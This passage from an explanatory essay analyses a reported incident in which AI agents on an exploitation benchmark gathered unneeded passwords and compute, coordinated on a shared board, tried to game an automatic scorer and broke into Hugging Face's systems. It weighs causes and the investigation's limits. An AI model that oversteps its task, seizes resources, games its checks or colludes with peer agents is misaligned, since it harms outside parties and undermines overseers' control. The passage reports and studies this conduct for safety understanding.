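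The agents also sought access, passwords and computing resources that they did not need for their tasks, because these would help with whatever they tried next. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour, and Bostrom had argued that even a modest goal could lead to it.

Other behaviour fits this explanation less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. In most of the report's examples, the agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the secret string, so they believed they had little to lose. But in their written reasoning they also appealed to fairness and to keeping promises. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher suggested that training them to cooperate in certain cases could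 have contributed to this. The agents might therefore have been following several learned habits, such as persisting, cooperating and accepting assignments, which happened to favour the same actions. Shard theory would predict roughly this kind of behaviour.

Not every agent went along, either. Readers of the report on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. They also noted that the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's systems later vetoed a plan to manipulate people. An agent that cared only about its score might also have vetoed the plan as too risky, so the veto doesn't prove a moral objection. But any restraints the agents had learned were too weak to stop most of the 533 that had already spent several hours on the board. Over 90% of them joined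 the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task.

The test itself was also faulty. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into as instructed. This was unintentional, as it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. An agent given one of these targets could pass only by cheating. Many agents also had enough computing budget to continue for days, and they could reach one another through a shared system. A commenter on LessWrong argues that ExploitGym was itself an important cause and that evaluators should stop using it.

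That explains why so many agents looked for ways to cheat, but not why they went on to break into an outside company. A person set an impossible exam might cheat or complain, but would rarely burgle another firm to find out how the exam is marked. Employers also set impossible tasks by mistake, so a system that is safe only when every task has a solution isn't safe enough to work unsupervised.

The three explanations can all be true. The faulty tasks removed the honest way to succeed, training had made the agents persistent, and the message board let one agent's discovery spread to the others. Researchers could find out how much each contributed by running the same models on tasks that all have solutions, or by telling them that giving up is acceptable. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

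OpenAI also restricted the investigation to a few weeks, and nearly all the evidence came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had agreed not to ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model's analysis was often written from the point of view of the agent it was describing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and one LessWrong commenter objected to calling the investigation independent. A reader who complained about the small team and narrow scope was told that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate.

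These limits affect the explanation more than the basic facts. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators agree that the break-in happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it at the time.

For people who accept the classic argument, this is the strongest evidence so far. Without malice, the systems treated a company's security as an obstacle to a test score. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It is strong evidence against the view that trained systems will stay within their task unless someone deliberately makes them malicious.

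Sceptics can accept all of that and still doubt the larger conclusion. The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and during the period under study they never found the general method they were looking for. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. A system that hides a long-term aim and resists control would behave differently. However, OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date, and the investigators did not examine those events.
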